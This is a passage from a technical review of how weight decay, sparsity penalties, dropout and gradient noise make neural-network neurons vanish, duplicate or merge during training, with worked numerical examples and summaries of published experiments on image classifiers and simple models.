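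In some models, parameters that have shrunk to almost zero make later training harder. Liu and colleagues studied gated sequence models such as Mamba, which carry a running summary of earlier text from token to token. When a token's embedding is almost zero, normalisation no longer cancels its scale, because the small constant added to prevent division by zero dominates the denominator. Each layer can then multiply the gradient by up to 1,000 during backpropagation. These models also multiply the summary by a function of the current token that is zero for a zero input, so the token's vector stays tiny through many layers and the gradient can grow by more than 30 orders of magnitude.

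Standard training software computes the total size of the gradients by summing their squares, and scales them all down if the total is too large. If one gradient is enormous, its square overflows to infinity, and dividing by an infinite total turns every gradient in the batch into zero. When Liu and colleagues trained Nemotron-3-Nano-4B further on Telugu text, which included tokens whose embeddings had vanished, this zeroed the new gradients on about 20% of the steps. Transformers mostly avoid the problem because attention adds vectors of normal size from earlier tokens. In the gated models, limiting the embedding gradients separately with a calculation that cannot overflow preserved the other updates and restored each affected row the first time its token appeared.

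## When penalties and dropout merge duplicates or keep them

Weight decay shrinks idle weights, but a penalty's effect on duplicates depends on how it combines their values. In the two-weight example, every point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1 fits the data, so a weak penalty determines which points are preferred. The L0 penalty counts the nonzero weights, L1 adds their absolute values, and L2 adds their squares (halved here).

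| Penalty | (1, 0) | (0.7, 0.3) | (½, ½) | (3, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| L1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| L2 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 6.5 |

When two duplicate weights have a fixed sum, the L0 penalty is lowest if one weight supplies the whole sum and the other is zero, while the L2 penalty is lowest if the two weights are equal. The L1 penalty is the same for every split in which neither weight is negative.

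Gradient descent cannot follow an L0 penalty, because the number of nonzero weights doesn't change until a weight is exactly zero. An L1 penalty of strength 0.1 subtracts the same amount from both positive weights at each step, so the run that ended at (0.7, 0.3) without a penalty now ends at (0.65, 0.25). In the run from (0.9, −0.3), the negative weight shrinks to zero and the run ends near (0.9, 0). L1 therefore removes a weight whose sign is opposite to the other's, but keeps duplicates with the same sign. An L2 penalty of the same strength brings both runs to about (0.48, 0.48).

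### Contributions that pass through several weights

Each contribution in the two-weight example depends on a single weight. A neuron's contribution depends on an input weight and an output weight, and a signal in a deeper network passes through one weight per layer. Suppose K weights y₁, …, y_K multiply to c. The average of their squares is at least the geometric mean of the squares:

(1/K) Σ yᵢ² ≥ (Π yᵢ²)^(1/K) = |c|^(2/K),

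with equality when all the weights are equally large. The lowest possible L2 cost of the contribution c is therefore

½ Σ yᵢ² = (K/2) |c|^(2/K).

An L2 penalty on the K factors of c thus acts as a penalty on |c|^q, with q = 2/K. This is ordinary L2 with one factor, L1 with two, and a penalty on the square root of |c| with four. Hoff (2016), in *Lasso, fractional norm and structured sparse estimation using a Hadamard product parametrization*, proves that the factored problem and the problem that penalizes |c|^q directly have the same lowest value for any loss, and that every local minimum of the first gives a local minimum of the second.

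If two fully separate paths each carry c/2, their combined L2 penalty is 2 · (K/2)|c/2|^(2/K), which is 2^(1−2/K) times the penalty for one path carrying c. This ratio is 0.5 for K = 1, 1 for K = 2, 1.26 for K = 3 and 1.41 for K = 4. As K grows, it approaches 2, the ratio for an L0 penalty. Splitting a single weight into copies therefore lowers the L2 penalty, splitting a neuron leaves it unchanged, and splitting a longer path into separate copies raises it.

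For example, a neuron with an input weight and an output weight of 1 has a penalty of ½(1² + 1²) = 1. Two copies with all four weights at 0.71 each contribute half the original output, and their total penalty is also 1. Under SGD, if each copy's input and output weights are equally large, the loss and the penalty change both copies' contributions by the same factor, so an uneven split stays uneven. AdamW tends to even out the split because it gives a large copy and a small one nearly the same update, while weight decay shrinks the difference between them.

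Longer products also make it harder for weak contributions to survive. Let s again be the best contribution without a penalty. At λ = 0.1, the smallest s for which keeping the contribution lowers the penalized loss rises from 0.1 for a two-weight neuron to about 0.36 for a three-weight path. Strong contributions, however, shrink less in longer products. With s = 5, the three-weight path keeps 4.94 and the two-weight neuron 4.90. For paths with three or more weights, zero is always a local minimum because decay outweighs the gradient when all the weights are tiny. A path that has vanished therefore does not come back.

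### Copies in a deep network

The ratio of 1.26 for three weights applies only if the two paths share no weights. In a chain with weights y₁, y₂ and y₃, we can instead copy only the neuron between y₁ and y₂. If both copies have input weight y₁/√2 and output weight y₂/√2, they contribute y₁y₂/2 each. Their squared weights add up to y₁² + y₂², as before, and y₃ is unchanged. Copying one neuron this way therefore preserves the sum of squared weights at any depth, as long as the copies share the layers around them.

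Copying both neurons of the chain also leaves the penalty unchanged if every copy in the first layer connects to every copy in the second. If all three original weights are 1, the two input weights and two output weights become 0.71, and the four weights in the middle become 0.5, so the squared weights in each layer still add up to 1. If the copies instead formed two separate paths, all six weights would need to be about 0.79 to keep the same output, which would raise the penalty from 1.5 to 1.89.

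The two arrangements differ in the rank of the middle weight matrix, which is the number of independent directions it passes on. In the connected copies, the matrix has 0.5 in every position and rank one, because both neurons in the second layer receive the same signal. In the isolated paths, the matrix is diagonal and has rank two. In a deep network, additional rank therefore raises the penalty, but additional neurons need not.

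### Low-rank weight matrices

A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it passes on each of its independent directions. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the L2 penalty on a single matrix is the sum of its squared singular values. By itself, this penalty favours spreading a signal over several directions, just as L2 favours (½, ½) over (1, 0). But if the network uses only the product of two matrices, the smallest total L2 penalty on the two matrices that yields a given product is proportional to the sum of the product's singular values. This is an L1 penalty on those singular values, so weak directions vanish.

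Attention heads contain two such products. A head compares positions in the text through the product of its key and query matrices, and writes to the residual stream through the product of its projection and value matrices. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) found in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* that weight decay significantly reduced the rank of both products, even when the model never saw the same data twice. They also found that the lower rank could hurt language models, and that setting the decay strength separately for attention layers had advantages.

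The effect may be small at the usual strength. In the language models that Han and colleagues pretrained, the default weight decay of 0.1 left the attention products at nearly full rank, while a decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the key–query product. Han and colleagues suggest that lower rank may be one reason their strongly decayed models adapted better to new tasks. This is compatible with the damage that Kobayashi and colleagues report, because a model can predict its pretraining text less well and still adapt better afterwards.

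Other kinds of network show a similar pattern. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* found that stronger weight decay reduced rank further, and that too much made the weights collapse. Moderate decay could improve performance on new data, and networks with very strong decay still generalised at much lower rank. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) compared four decay strengths in networks that predict a numerical value. Only the strongest, 0.001, aligned each layer's weights with the features it received, which the paper interprets as a bias towards low rank. Activity unrelated to the target faded even without decay, though in fewer of the early layers, so decay did not cause all of the simplification.

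*SGD and Weight Decay Secretly Minimize the Rank of Your Neural Network* (2022) examined weight decay combined with small batches. In a fully connected layer, the gradient from one example is the product of a column and a row of numbers, so it has rank one. The random initial matrix usually has full rank. If all the gradients lie in a few directions, the initial values in the other directions keep the rank high until weight decay removes them.

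### Adding factors to make weights vanish

An L1 penalty should bring useless weights to zero, but plain gradient descent overshoots because the penalty's gradient stays the same size however small the weight is. If the learning rate and penalty strength are both 0.1, a useless weight of 0.004 alternates between 0.004 and −0.006. Ziyin and Wang (2022) avoid this in *spred* by replacing each weight v with a product of two factors and applying an L2 penalty to both. This is equivalent to an L1 penalty on v, and they prove that it adds no bad local minima, even for a neural network. On a linear problem with a known solution, their method found the right answer at every sparsity level tested, while gradient descent on the L1 penalty never reached a sparse solution.

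Ziyin and Wang trained ResNet18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, on CIFAR-10 with and without the added factors. Both versions reached 93% accuracy, but the factored one had many more weights close to zero. After deleting weights below a threshold, they kept accuracy above 90% with one weight in 500. The other methods they tested needed about five times as many. The method also works on a network that has already been trained, because each weight v can be split into two factors of size √|v|. Applied this way on ImageNet, it gave the best accuracy then known at 80% sparsity, though only from the better of two pretrained networks.

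If a network has factored input and output weights, a single-input neuron's contribution is a product of four factors. Splitting the neuron into two copies then multiplies the penalty by 1.41. An ordinary L1 penalty on both weights has the same effect. The L1 penalty does not depend on how two duplicates share their output weights, but it increases when the whole neuron is duplicated.

*Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Optimization with Reparameterization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses more factors. Its method, ReWA, writes each weight as x = y^K and applies weight decay to y. The gradient for y contains y^(K−1), which almost vanishes near zero, so a weight that starts negative can fail to cross zero even if its best value is positive. ReWA rescales the steps to reduce this effect, which also changes the penalty. With K = 9 and the settings chosen for CIFAR-10, the penalty is close to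 |x|^(8/9) instead of |x|^(2/9), so splitting one weight into two equal halves raises it by only about 8%.

Xu and colleagues also show that extra factors don't remove idle weights by themselves. Suppose the loss is x₁², so x₂ is idle, and every factor starts at 1. Without decay, x₂ stays at 1 throughout training, but decay shrinks all its factors and brings x₂ to zero. Their theorem extends this to losses that are lowest at zero, provided that all updates stay within a fixed part of parameter space and the starting point lies partly outside the directions training can change. The starting point matters because with the loss ½(w₁ + w₂)², for instance, gradient descent from (1, 1) moves along (1, 1) and brings both weights to zero without decay.

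On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with ReWA stayed accurate until fewer than about one weight in 100 remained. With AdamW as the optimiser, accuracy was 91.6% with one weight in 10 remaining, 90.3% with one in 122 and 82.3% with one in 158. Ziyin and Wang's figure of one in 500 isn't directly comparable, because they fitted a curve to the best results from many penalty strengths. On ImageNet, ReWA also kept a ResNet-50 accurate with relatively few weights.

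The experiments only partly support the need for decay. In versions without the step rescaling, adding decay made little difference on CIFAR-10 but substantially improved accuracy at a given sparsity on ImageNet. The theorem concerns large initial values, whereas these networks start with small ones. Earlier work that Xu and colleagues cite found that, at least in simple models, products of weights that start small can become sparse without decay, which may explain the CIFAR-10 result.

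### Why dropout makes copies cheaper

At every training step, dropout multiplies each neuron's output by 1/p with probability p and by 0 otherwise, which leaves the average output unchanged. The multiplier has variance 1/p − 1 = (1 − p)/p, so a neuron that contributes wx to the network's output adds a variance of ((1 − p)/p) · w²x².

If n equal copies share this contribution, each provides wx/n. Dropout switches them off independently, so their variances add up:

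n · ((1 − p)/p) · (wx/n)² = ((1 − p)/p) · w²x²/n.

With a squared loss, the expected loss increases by half of this variance. For a contribution of 1 and p = ½, the increase is 0.5 with a single neuron, 0.25 with two copies and 0.05 with ten. Weight decay on both layers would penalize all three equally.

Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, derive the general form of this penalty for dropout in the last hidden layer. It is the sum of each neuron's squared contribution, averaged over the training data and multiplied by (1 − p)/(2p). They tested it by training networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Test accuracy was about the same with the penalty alone as with dropout, over 88%, compared with 79% with neither. Dropout, unlike weight decay, does not shrink the weights of a silent neuron, because a neuron that contributes nothing to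 the output adds nothing to the penalty.

Dropout also makes the updates noisy. Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, separated this noise from the change in the expected loss and found that both regularise the network. Dropout favours copies through the change in the expected loss, so it still favours them when the learning rate is tiny.

### Copies and aligned neurons

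Zhang and Xu also found that dropout causes condensation, in which many neurons' input weights align with a few shared directions. Aligned neurons are duplicates because they compute the same feature up to scale, so condensation is consistent with a reward for redundancy. Zhang and Xu describe a condensed network as less complex. It is equivalent to a narrower network, although no neurons have been removed.

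An example with two training inputs shows why duplicate neurons have a smaller penalty than specialized ones. Suppose two neurons' outputs must add up to 2 on each input. If each neuron handles one input, their outputs are (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the squares of these outputs sum to 8. The sum is also 8 if one neuron outputs 2 on both inputs and the other outputs 0. If both neurons output (1, 1), the sum is only 4. This is the minimum, because any difference between the two neurons' outputs increases the sum. If both are ReLU neurons active on both inputs, and the inputs aren't multiples of each other (counting the bias as an input), equal outputs require parallel input weights.

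Zhang and Xu chose initial weights so large that ordinary training barely changed their directions. Without dropout, the weights of networks with 1,000 neurons stayed close to their initial values, but with dropout they condensed onto a few directions. When dropout was turned on after 200,000 steps of training without it, the network moved from its existing solution to a condensed one. Ordinary SGD with batches of two examples did not cause noticeable condensation, so not all noise has this effect. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 also had fewer distinct filter directions with dropout, where filters count as the same if the cosine similarity of their weights is above 0.95.

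Zhang and Xu saw no condensation when they used only one training example. The penalty depends only on the neurons' outputs, which can be the same on that example even when their input weights point in different directions.

### Near-copies in wide networks

Wide networks can also form copies without dropout. For example, Doimo and colleagues found clones, which are groups of neurons, in the last layer of wide image classifiers. A linear map from a single clone could reconstruct the activity of the whole layer, with small errors that were almost uncorrelated between neurons. This duplication is looser than condensation because the neurons within a clone need not resemble one another.

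Clones formed in two stages. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlations between the reconstruction errors fell until about epoch 160 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when the whole network reached zero training error. Over the next 20 epochs, groups of 128 and 256 neurons also reached zero training error, and the test error fell slightly. In the same network without weight decay, the correlations stayed high throughout. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) presents the same evidence and interpretation, so it isn't an independent replication.

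Clones also depended on the capacity of the earlier layers. Widening only the intermediate layers could produce clones in a last layer of fixed width, but widening only the last layer did not produce them when the rest of the network was too narrow to fit the training data. Doimo and colleagues don't derive why clones need weight decay. Part of the reason may be that an L2 penalty on the output weights favours spreading a signal over many neurons.

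### What a given penalty implies about copies

Whether a penalty favours copies depends on both its type and which weights it covers. The table gives the lowest penalty for two equal copies relative to that for one neuron with the same total contribution. Where a penalty covers only the output weights, the input weights stay fixed.

| Penalty | Cost of two copies relative to one |
|---|---|
| L0 on input and output weights | 2 |
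| L1 on input and output weights | 1.41 |
| L1 on output weights only | 1 |
| L2 on input and output weights | 1 |
| L2 on output weights only | 0.5 |
| Dropout on the neurons' outputs | 0.5 |

Normalisation can make L2 favour copies where it would otherwise be neutral. Input weights followed by normalisation can shrink without changing the output, so they add almost nothing to the penalty on a copy. If the training recipe also exempts the normalisation's scale parameters from decay, only the output weights add meaningfully to the penalty, which is lowest when they are split evenly between the copies.

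Training won't necessarily create copies of a neuron, even if they would reduce the penalty. Weight decay can even out the output weights of neurons that already compute the same feature, but something else, such as dropout, gradient noise or the early phase of training, has to align their input weights first.

When a penalty favours copies, neurons with small output weights can matter a lot as a group. Suppose ten duplicates each have an activation of 1 and an output weight of 0.1, and an unrelated neuron has the same activation and an output weight of 0.15. Magnitude pruning would delete all ten duplicates before the unrelated neuron, although together they contribute 1 to the output. Testing the duplicates one at a time would not reveal the problem, because with a squared loss and a network that fits its data, removing one raises the loss by only 0.005, while removing all ten raises it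 by 0.5. An engineer who has trained with dropout, or with L2 on the output weights alone, should therefore look for neurons with similar activity and test removing them as a group.

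## How gradient noise removes or merges neurons

During SGD, different batches of data may push a neuron's weights in different directions. This variation, called gradient noise, need not cancel out. Chen, Kunin and colleagues showed in *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) that it can shrink a neuron's weights to zero or make two neurons identical, even if this keeps the training loss higher than it could be. This process, which they call stochastic collapse, requires no penalty on the weights, but it cannot affect idle neurons because they receive no gradient noise.

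### Weights that SGD cannot separate or revive

Suppose a neuron's input weights, bias and output weights are all zero, and its activation function outputs zero when its input is zero, as ReLU and most others do. The gradient for each output weight is proportional to the neuron's activation, which is zero. The gradients for the input weights and bias are proportional to the output weights, which are also zero. This holds for every training example, so no batch can change the neuron's weights or bias.

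Two neurons in the same layer with equal input weights, biases and output weights get equal gradients on every example, so they stay equal. The parameter settings where two neurons match in this way form what Chen and colleagues call an invariant set, a region that SGD never leaves once it enters, whatever the learning rate, batch size or data order. A layer of 512 neurons has 512 invariant sets in which one neuron's weights and bias are all zero, and 130,816 in which two neurons are identical.

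*Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (Ziyin, 2023) explains these sets by mirror symmetry. Exchanging two neurons doesn't change the loss on any example. If s measures the difference between their weights, the loss is the same at s and −s, so its slope at s = 0 is zero. Close to s = 0, the slope is roughly proportional to s, and so is the noise in the gradient. The noise therefore shrinks as the two neurons become more alike and is zero when they are identical.

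Gradient noise can merge neurons only if it acts on the difference between them. This can happen when SGD trains both the input and output weights of two neurons, but not in the two-weight example.

### Why a typical run shrinks while the average grows

Random steps can add up to a steady decline, as in a neuron with one input weight w and one output weight a. Suppose its input is always 1, its output is aw, and the target y is either 6 or −5 with equal probability. With a squared loss, the best value of aw is the average target, 0.5. While aw is tiny, the error is almost exactly −y, and a step of SGD adds ηyw to a and ηya to w. If the two weights are equal, each step multiplies both by 1 + ηy.

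At a learning rate of 0.1, this factor is either 1.6 or 0.5. Its average is 1.05, so the weights averaged over many runs grow by 5% per step. But a typical run contains about as many small factors as large ones, and 1.6 × 0.5 is 0.8, so its weights shrink by about 11% per step. At a learning rate of 0.01, the factors are 1.06 and 0.95, whose product is 1.007, so the neuron's weights slowly grow.

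Ziyin gives the general condition. Let h be the curvature of the loss on a single batch, in the direction leading away from the invariant set. Each step multiplies the distance from the set by 1 − ηh, and the distance shrinks to zero if the average of log|1 − ηh| is negative. In the example, h is −6 or 5, with an average of −0.5, so gradient descent on all the data at once would move the neuron away from zero at either learning rate.

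Chen and colleagues study the same effect in continuous time, with the equation

dθ = μθ dt + ζθ dB.

Here θ > 0 is the distance from the invariant set, μ is the growth rate of the average, ζ is the strength of the noise, and dB is a random increment with mean zero and variance dt. The logarithm of θ shows what happens in a typical run. To second order, d log θ = dθ/θ − ½(dθ/θ)². The square of ζ dB averages ζ² dt, and the other squared terms are negligible, so

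d log θ = (μ − ζ²/2) dt + ζ dB.

The average of θ grows as e^(μt), but its median changes as e^((μ − ζ²/2)t). If μ is less than ζ²/2, θ collapses to zero in almost every run, given enough time.

With μ = 0.02 and ζ = 0.3, for example, ζ²/2 is 0.045 and log θ falls by 0.025 per unit of time on average. After 200 units, the average of θ has grown about 55-fold (e⁴), while the median has shrunk to 0.7% of its starting value (e⁻⁵). About 12% of runs end above their starting value, and fewer than 2% end above the average, because a few very large values raise it. An engineer usually trains a network once, so the median is the better guide to what will happen.

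### How noise can remove a useful neuron

In terms of a loss L(θ), the growth rate μ is −L″(0), so the condition for collapse is

L″(0) + ζ²/2 > 0.

If L″(0) is positive, zero is a minimum and gradient descent moves towards it even without noise. If L″(0) is negative, zero is a maximum along this direction, but strong enough noise still attracts the weights to it. In a network with many parameters, such a point is often a saddle point, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. The noise strength ζ² is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, so a high learning rate or a small batch should make collapse more likely.

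Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the loss L = ¼(θ² − 1.5)², which is zero at θ = ±1.22 and has a local maximum of 0.56 at θ = 0. In simulations, runs with ζ = 0.1 settled near the two minima. With ζ = 1 they spread out towards zero, and with ζ = 2.5 they collapsed onto the maximum. The predicted threshold for collapse is ζ = √3, about 1.73.

They also derive a condition for a single neuron, w₂σ(w₁x), where σ is the activation function. The neuron trains on a squared loss, with fresh random noise of amplitude ν added to the labels at every step. If its weights start close enough to zero, they are likely to stay there when

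σ′(0) · ην²/2 > |Σ xᵢyᵢ| / Σ xᵢ².

The right-hand side is the slope of the best straight line through the origin, which measures the signal, or how much the neuron could learn from the data. The left-hand side measures the noise. In the example with targets of 6 and −5, the signal is 0.5 and each target is 5.5 from their average. The noise term is about 1.5 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.15 at 0.01, so the formula also predicts collapse only at the higher rate. In simulations of a neuron with 32 data points, the probability of collapse rose sharply at the predicted noise level. The theorem assumes an activation function that is smooth at zero, so it doesn't cover ReLU.

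Removing neurons with a weak signal can improve performance on new data if that signal is mostly an accident of the training set. Chen and colleagues show this for a two-layer linear network, under special assumptions about its initial weights and noise. The network learns each independent direction in the data separately, and a direction of strength s collapses if s < ην²/2. A neuron under an L2 penalty of strength ην²/2 has the same threshold, and they conjecture that the average course of training is also the same.

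Lowering the learning rate lowers this threshold, so some collapsed directions can grow again. They start closer to zero if the high rate lasted longer. At a given growth rate, a direction that has shrunk to 10⁻⁶ takes twice as long to grow back to 1 as one at 10⁻³. Strong directions therefore recover first, and training may end before the weak ones return. In simulations with a true signal in 8 of 64 directions, noisier training gave a lower test error after the learning rate dropped.

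### Counting independent neurons in image classifiers

Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in deep networks by training VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. They replaced ReLU with GELU, a smooth function of similar shape, because ReLU's rescaling symmetry may create larger invariant sets, which would have made vanished and identical neurons harder to identify.

They counted a neuron as vanishing if the norms of its input and output weights were below 10% of the largest in its layer. To find identical neurons, they joined each remaining neuron's input and output weights into one vector w and computed

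distance = 2‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖² / (‖wᵢ‖² + ‖wⱼ‖²).

This distance is 0 for identical neurons and about 2 for unrelated ones. They grouped neurons closer than 0.1 and counted each group as one independent neuron. For vectors of equal length, 0.1 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.95. This criterion is stricter than the one for duplicates, because a pair with the same input weights but output weights of 0.7 and 0.3 might fail it.

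Several layers contained large groups of nearly identical neurons. Neurons with similar input weights also had similar output weights, as the theory predicts. Other layers showed little sign of collapse, and the distances between their neurons stayed close to 2.

Higher learning rates usually left fewer independent neurons after 100,000 steps. In VGG-16, the share of independent neurons fell steeply between the seventh and eighth convolutional layers, where the width doubles from 256 to 512, so much of the extra width went unused. In ResNet-18, the share rose and fell from layer to layer. Chen and colleagues attribute this to residual connections, which add one layer's activations to those of a later layer. Two neurons linked this way to an earlier pair can become permanently identical only if the earlier pair does too.

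In theory, halving the batch size should act like doubling the learning rate, but batch size had no such regular effect on the number of independent neurons. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because training departed from their theory in two ways, though they did not test either explanation. SGD normally goes through the whole dataset before it reuses an example, so successive batches are not independent, and random changes to the training images add noise of their own.

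In another experiment, Chen and colleagues varied how long they trained a network at a high learning rate. At a rate of 0.1, the training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by 10,000 steps. The researchers lowered the rate to 0.01 after 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 steps. The later they lowered it, the fewer independent neurons the network had at that point and the higher its final test accuracy. The extra steps at the high rate therefore changed the network even though its loss and accuracy hardly moved during them. But the experiment doesn't show that having fewer independent neurons caused the better accuracy, since a longer high-rate phase can change other things too.

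### Separating noise from weight decay

All these deep-network runs used weight decay of 0.0005 and momentum of 0.9, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of noise. In the usual implementation, momentum accumulates the decay along with the gradients, so a weight that receives no gradient halves about every 1,400 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 and every 14,000 steps at 0.01. Decay alone would therefore make more neurons vanish at higher learning rates and after longer training, the same pattern that stochastic collapse predicts.

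Strong enough weight decay can also merge two neurons without noise, because replacing each neuron's weights with the pair's average reduces the sum of squared weights. Ziyin's condition includes both noise and weight decay. Decay adds a constant to the curvature h, so collapse requires less noise.

Ziyin trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with and without weight decay, keeping the learning rate at 0.1 and the batch size at 128. The 128 neurons of the second-to-last layer formed blocks with highly correlated activity when weight decay was 0.001, but such blocks were rare without it. This suggests that noise at an ordinary level did not merge many neurons by itself, though the test covered one layer and measured activity instead of weights. The dropout experiments by Zhang and Xu also suggest this, since SGD with batches of just two examples caused no noticeable condensation.

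Simple models give clearer evidence that noise can have this effect on its own. Ziyin trained a linear model with 200 inputs on one example at a time, without decay or momentum. When each weight was a product of two factors, higher learning rates made the solution sparser, but an ordinary linear model did not become sparse at any learning rate. In a second experiment, noisy labels or a high learning rate reduced the rank of the product of two weight matrices. Adding a fixed identity matrix to each matrix removed the symmetry, and the product then kept its full rank.

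### Large steps

*SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2022) reports a related effect without any explicit penalty. With large steps, SGD can jump back and forth between the sides of a valley in the loss, so the loss stops falling. While the loss stays high, the remaining errors keep producing noise, and the network moves towards sparser features. The longer this phase lasted, the sparser the features became. Chen and colleagues point out that this work compares neurons by their activity, and that having similar weights is a stronger condition. The work is therefore better evidence that noise simplifies what a network computes than that noise removes neurons.

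Large steps can also merge neurons without noise. Yang, Poggio and colleagues (2025), in *Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning*, prove that if two neurons are a distance d apart, their distance d′ after one step of gradient descent satisfies

(1 − ηK)d ≤ d′ ≤ (1 + ηK)d,

where K is the largest curvature of the loss. The upper limit means that identical neurons never split. The lower limit means that different neurons can become exactly identical only if the learning rate is at least 1/K. In practice, the curvature under gradient descent often rises during training until it reaches about 2/η, which is past this threshold.

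Below the threshold, neurons can still become almost identical. With ηK = 0.01, the limit allows the distance between two neurons to shrink by up to 1% per step, which would leave about 0.004% of it after 1,000 steps. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out gradual collapse at low learning rates.

Yang and colleagues tested the theory on a network with 1,024 hidden neurons that classifies handwritten digits, without weight decay. They placed the initial weights on a sphere and counted the separate pieces, loops and cavities in the cloud of neurons during training. With gradient descent, the counts stayed the same at a learning rate of 0.02 and changed at 0.5. The gradient noise was fairly weak because each batch had 1,024 images, so the result fits the idea that large steps can be enough without strong noise. But the shape of the cloud can change without many neurons merging, so these counts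 don't measure how many redundant neurons the network gained.

### Adam, large batches and language models

The argument for collapse is weaker for Adam than for SGD. As a neuron nears an invariant set, the gradients acting on it shrink, and so do SGD's steps. Adam's steps can stay about as large as the learning rate, so a weight might fluctuate around zero instead of shrinking to it. But Ziyin, citing earlier work, reports that methods like Adam also converge to saddle points created by symmetry.

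Yang and colleagues prove that identical neurons stay identical under Adam if their running averages also match. They do not prove the limits on how fast distances between neurons change under Adam. In their experiments, the cloud of neurons changed shape at a learning rate of 0.001. At 0.00001, it kept its shape at first, then changed after the curvature had risen.

One of Ziyin's experiments with Adam shows that the kind of noise matters. A linear model with factored weights learned ten tasks one after another, and more of its parameters stopped receiving gradients as the tasks went on. Adding a little noise to every gradient prevented this increase. Unlike the noise from small batches, the added noise doesn't fade as weights approach zero, so it can move a weight away from zero after it has vanished.

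Whether collapse matters in large language models depends partly on how much gradient noise remains late in training. In *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) distinguish networks that can fit every training example from those that cannot. If a network can, every example's gradient vanishes at the optimum, so the noise disappears and collapse would have to happen earlier. If it cannot, as they say is true of many large foundation models, the noise persists even at the optimum, though large batches and a falling learning rate weaken it.

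Few of these experiments resemble how developers train language models. Ziyin's transformer experiment used one or two attention layers and computed every gradient from the full dataset, so it tested weight decay without batch noise. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no large-scale tests, and Chen and colleagues tested their theory of collapse only on image classifiers and simpler models. These results make it plausible that noise removes some neurons from a language model, but give no estimate of how many.

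## How neurons compete early in training

A neuron can stay small because other neurons learned its task first. This can happen without gradient noise or a penalty on the weights, but it requires small initial weights. In *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race*, Pinson (2026) followed individual neurons in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and two output classes. Neurons turn towards shared directions (alignment), start to grow as they come close to them (unlocking), and then slow each other down (racing), because the first to grow reduce the error that would have trained the rest.

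### Turning towards a shared direction

A ReLU neuron gets a gradient only from the examples that activate it, so each neuron in effect trains on its own part of the data. Gradient descent turns the neuron's input weights towards a vector γ (unrelated to the scale parameter γ of batch normalisation). This vector is a weighted sum of the inputs that activate the neuron. Each input's weight is the size of the network's current error on that example, with a positive sign if the neuron raises the output for the example's class and a negative sign otherwise.

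At first, a network with small initial weights gives both classes a probability of about ½ on every example, so all the errors are about equally large. For a neuron that promotes class 1, γ then points along the sum of the class 1 inputs that activate it minus the sum of the class 2 inputs that activate it. Suppose the inputs are (2, 1) and (1, 1) in class 1 and (0, 1) in class 2. Two neurons that promote class 1, with input weights (1, 1) and (1, 3), are both active on all three inputs, so both turn towards (3, 2) − (0, 1) = (3, 1).

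Neurons that start with similar input weights activate on similar examples and so have similar targets. Pinson conjectures that as these neurons' input weights change direction, the neurons come to activate on the same examples, which gives the whole group a single target until the loss drops. The output weights align too. A neuron that responds more strongly to class 1 comes to raise the output for class 1 and lower the output for class 2.

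### Growth depends on the angle

A neuron far from its target direction turns quickly and hardly grows. Let δ be the angle between its input weights and γ, and let a be the norm of its input weights times the norm of its output weights. While the errors are still near their initial size and δ changes slowly, Pinson gives the growth of a as

a(t) ∝ exp(η‖γ‖cos(δ) t),

where η is the learning rate. (Pinson writes λ for the learning rate, but λ stands for the strength of weight decay here.)

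If two neurons start at the same size with cosines of 0.9 and 0.5, then by the time η‖γ‖t reaches 10, the first has grown by a factor of e⁹ (about 8,100) and the second by e⁵ (about 150), making the first about 55 times as large. The derivation in Pinson's appendix gives twice this exponent for a, so the same ratio appears in half the time.

Once the leading neurons are large enough to improve the predictions, the errors shrink, and so does γ for every neuron in the group. The other neurons then change direction and grow more slowly. They can remain near their initial size for the rest of training, although they are active on the data and would grow if the errors increased again.

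The more the fastest-growing neurons have to grow to fit the data, the more unequal the neurons become. All neurons in a group share γ, so if their angles stay fixed, the logarithms of their growth factors are proportional to their cosines. When a neuron with a cosine of 0.9 has grown 1,000-fold, one with a cosine of 0.5 has grown about 46-fold, which is 22 times less. If the first neuron only has to grow tenfold, the second grows 3.6-fold, and the gap is a factor of 2.8. Smaller initial weights have to grow more to fit the data, so they leave more neurons far behind.

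### Learning in steps

In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) describe the same competition for a wider class of two-layer networks. They call a neuron dormant while its weights are too small to affect the output, and active once the weights are large enough to do so. A dormant neuron's utility is the average product of its output and the network's remaining error, calculated as if the neuron's weights had a norm of 1. Its weights turn in the direction that increases this utility. Dormant neurons don't affect one another, because none of them changes the error yet.

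For a ReLU neuron, the logarithm of the weight norm grows at a rate proportional to the utility, and the neuron becomes active when the norm reaches about 1. At constant utility, a neuron that starts with a norm of 10⁻⁶ therefore takes twice as long to become active as one that starts at 10⁻³. The active neurons then together reduce the loss as far as they can, which changes the remaining error and so the directions that the dormant neurons turn toward. The loss curve looks like a staircase, with a plateau while dormant neurons turn and a sudden drop when one becomes active. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) also uses this account.

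The process stops when the loss reaches a local minimum, and any neurons that are still dormant stay dormant. The number of neurons in use thus depends on how many steps the task takes, and making the network wider adds dormant neurons. Kunin and colleagues prove that their account matches gradient descent exactly for a simple linear model, in the limit where the initial weights shrink to zero. In other networks it agrees with their experiments, but there is no general proof yet.

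### Experiments with 250 neurons

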